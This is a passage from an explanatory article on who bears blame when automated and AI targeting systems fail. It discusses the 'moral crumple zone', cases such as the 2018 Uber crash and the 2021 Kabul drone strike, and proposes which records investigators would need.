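An inquiry may also be too quick to blame the nearest human operator for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation and society, calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

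Elish's examples are civilian. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, but each time they did lower it, the stall warning came back on, as if they had made a mistake. Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts, but not yet on that aircraft.

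The closest parallel to the cyclist's death is a March 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misclassified the woman. Uber's system had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

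Elish studies how the American public assigns blame, not how courts should assign liability. The operators in these cases did make mistakes; the Uber driver was looking down shortly before the crash. If operators never faced consequences, they would have less reason to check a label. But a mistake near the end of a chain of events is easier to see than the decisions that made it likely.

Military approvals make this worse because each one is recorded with a name and a time. The log for the baker's van would record that one operator pressed one button. It would probably not record that the software had failed on vans in testing, or that the operator had received 40 proposals that hour. An operator should face blame for ignoring a doubt or not doing the job, but not for missing something the screen did not show.

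### Records for each function

In one of Elish's cases, the operator was not blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had already spent months tracing them to its software. Investigators would need enough evidence to trace a robot's mistake in the same way. Abou-Elias and Mauldin, of the group Women for Weapons Trade Transparency, are among those concerned that the error may lie in a sensor, the code, an algorithm or a person's orders. A record of the final command is therefore not enough to find it.

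| Function | Records to keep | What they would help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Raw sensor data, object labels, speed and braking | When the robot detected the cyclist, and as what |
| Radio link | Signal strength, delays, commands sent and received | Whether an order to stop could have arrived |
| Recognition | Original images, labels, confidence scores, exact software version | Whether engineers knew of this type of error |
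| Ranking | Every candidate target and its place in the list | Whether the software moved the van to the top |
| Approval | The operator's screen, time available, other tasks, doubts raised | Whether the operator had a fair chance to notice |
| Firing | Times of the approval, the shots and any order to stop | Whether anyone could still have cancelled |
| Command and purchase | Orders, test results, legal review, earlier incident reports | Who knew about the fault beforehand |

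The original images matter more than the labels, because an investigator who has only the words "military truck" knows no more than the operator did. With the images and the same version of the software, engineers can rerun the decision and change one thing at a time, such as replacing the dirt track with a paved road. This may reveal the cause even if nobody can fully explain how the model works.

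The Senate's draft rule on keeping target selection data would cover recognition and ranking, but probably not an unarmed robot's driving. Who keeps the records also matters, because the army that may owe compensation usually holds all the evidence. Sending a sealed copy of them to an inspector outside the chain of command after every death would be an inexpensive safeguard.

### Rulings so far

No court is known to have convicted or acquitted anyone of a war crime for a mistake like the one at the crossroads. Bo wrote in May 2025 that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. The strike on the school in Minab may become an important test if the Pentagon publishes its findings.

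Investigators have ruled on similar mistakes in which people identified the target. On August 29, 2021, an American drone crew in Kabul attacked a white Toyota that they and their commanders believed was carrying explosives for the Islamic State. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general found errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law of war. The Pentagon punished nobody but promised payments to the relatives. If software had misidentified the Toyota, the same reasoning would probably have cleared everyone who honestly relied on it.
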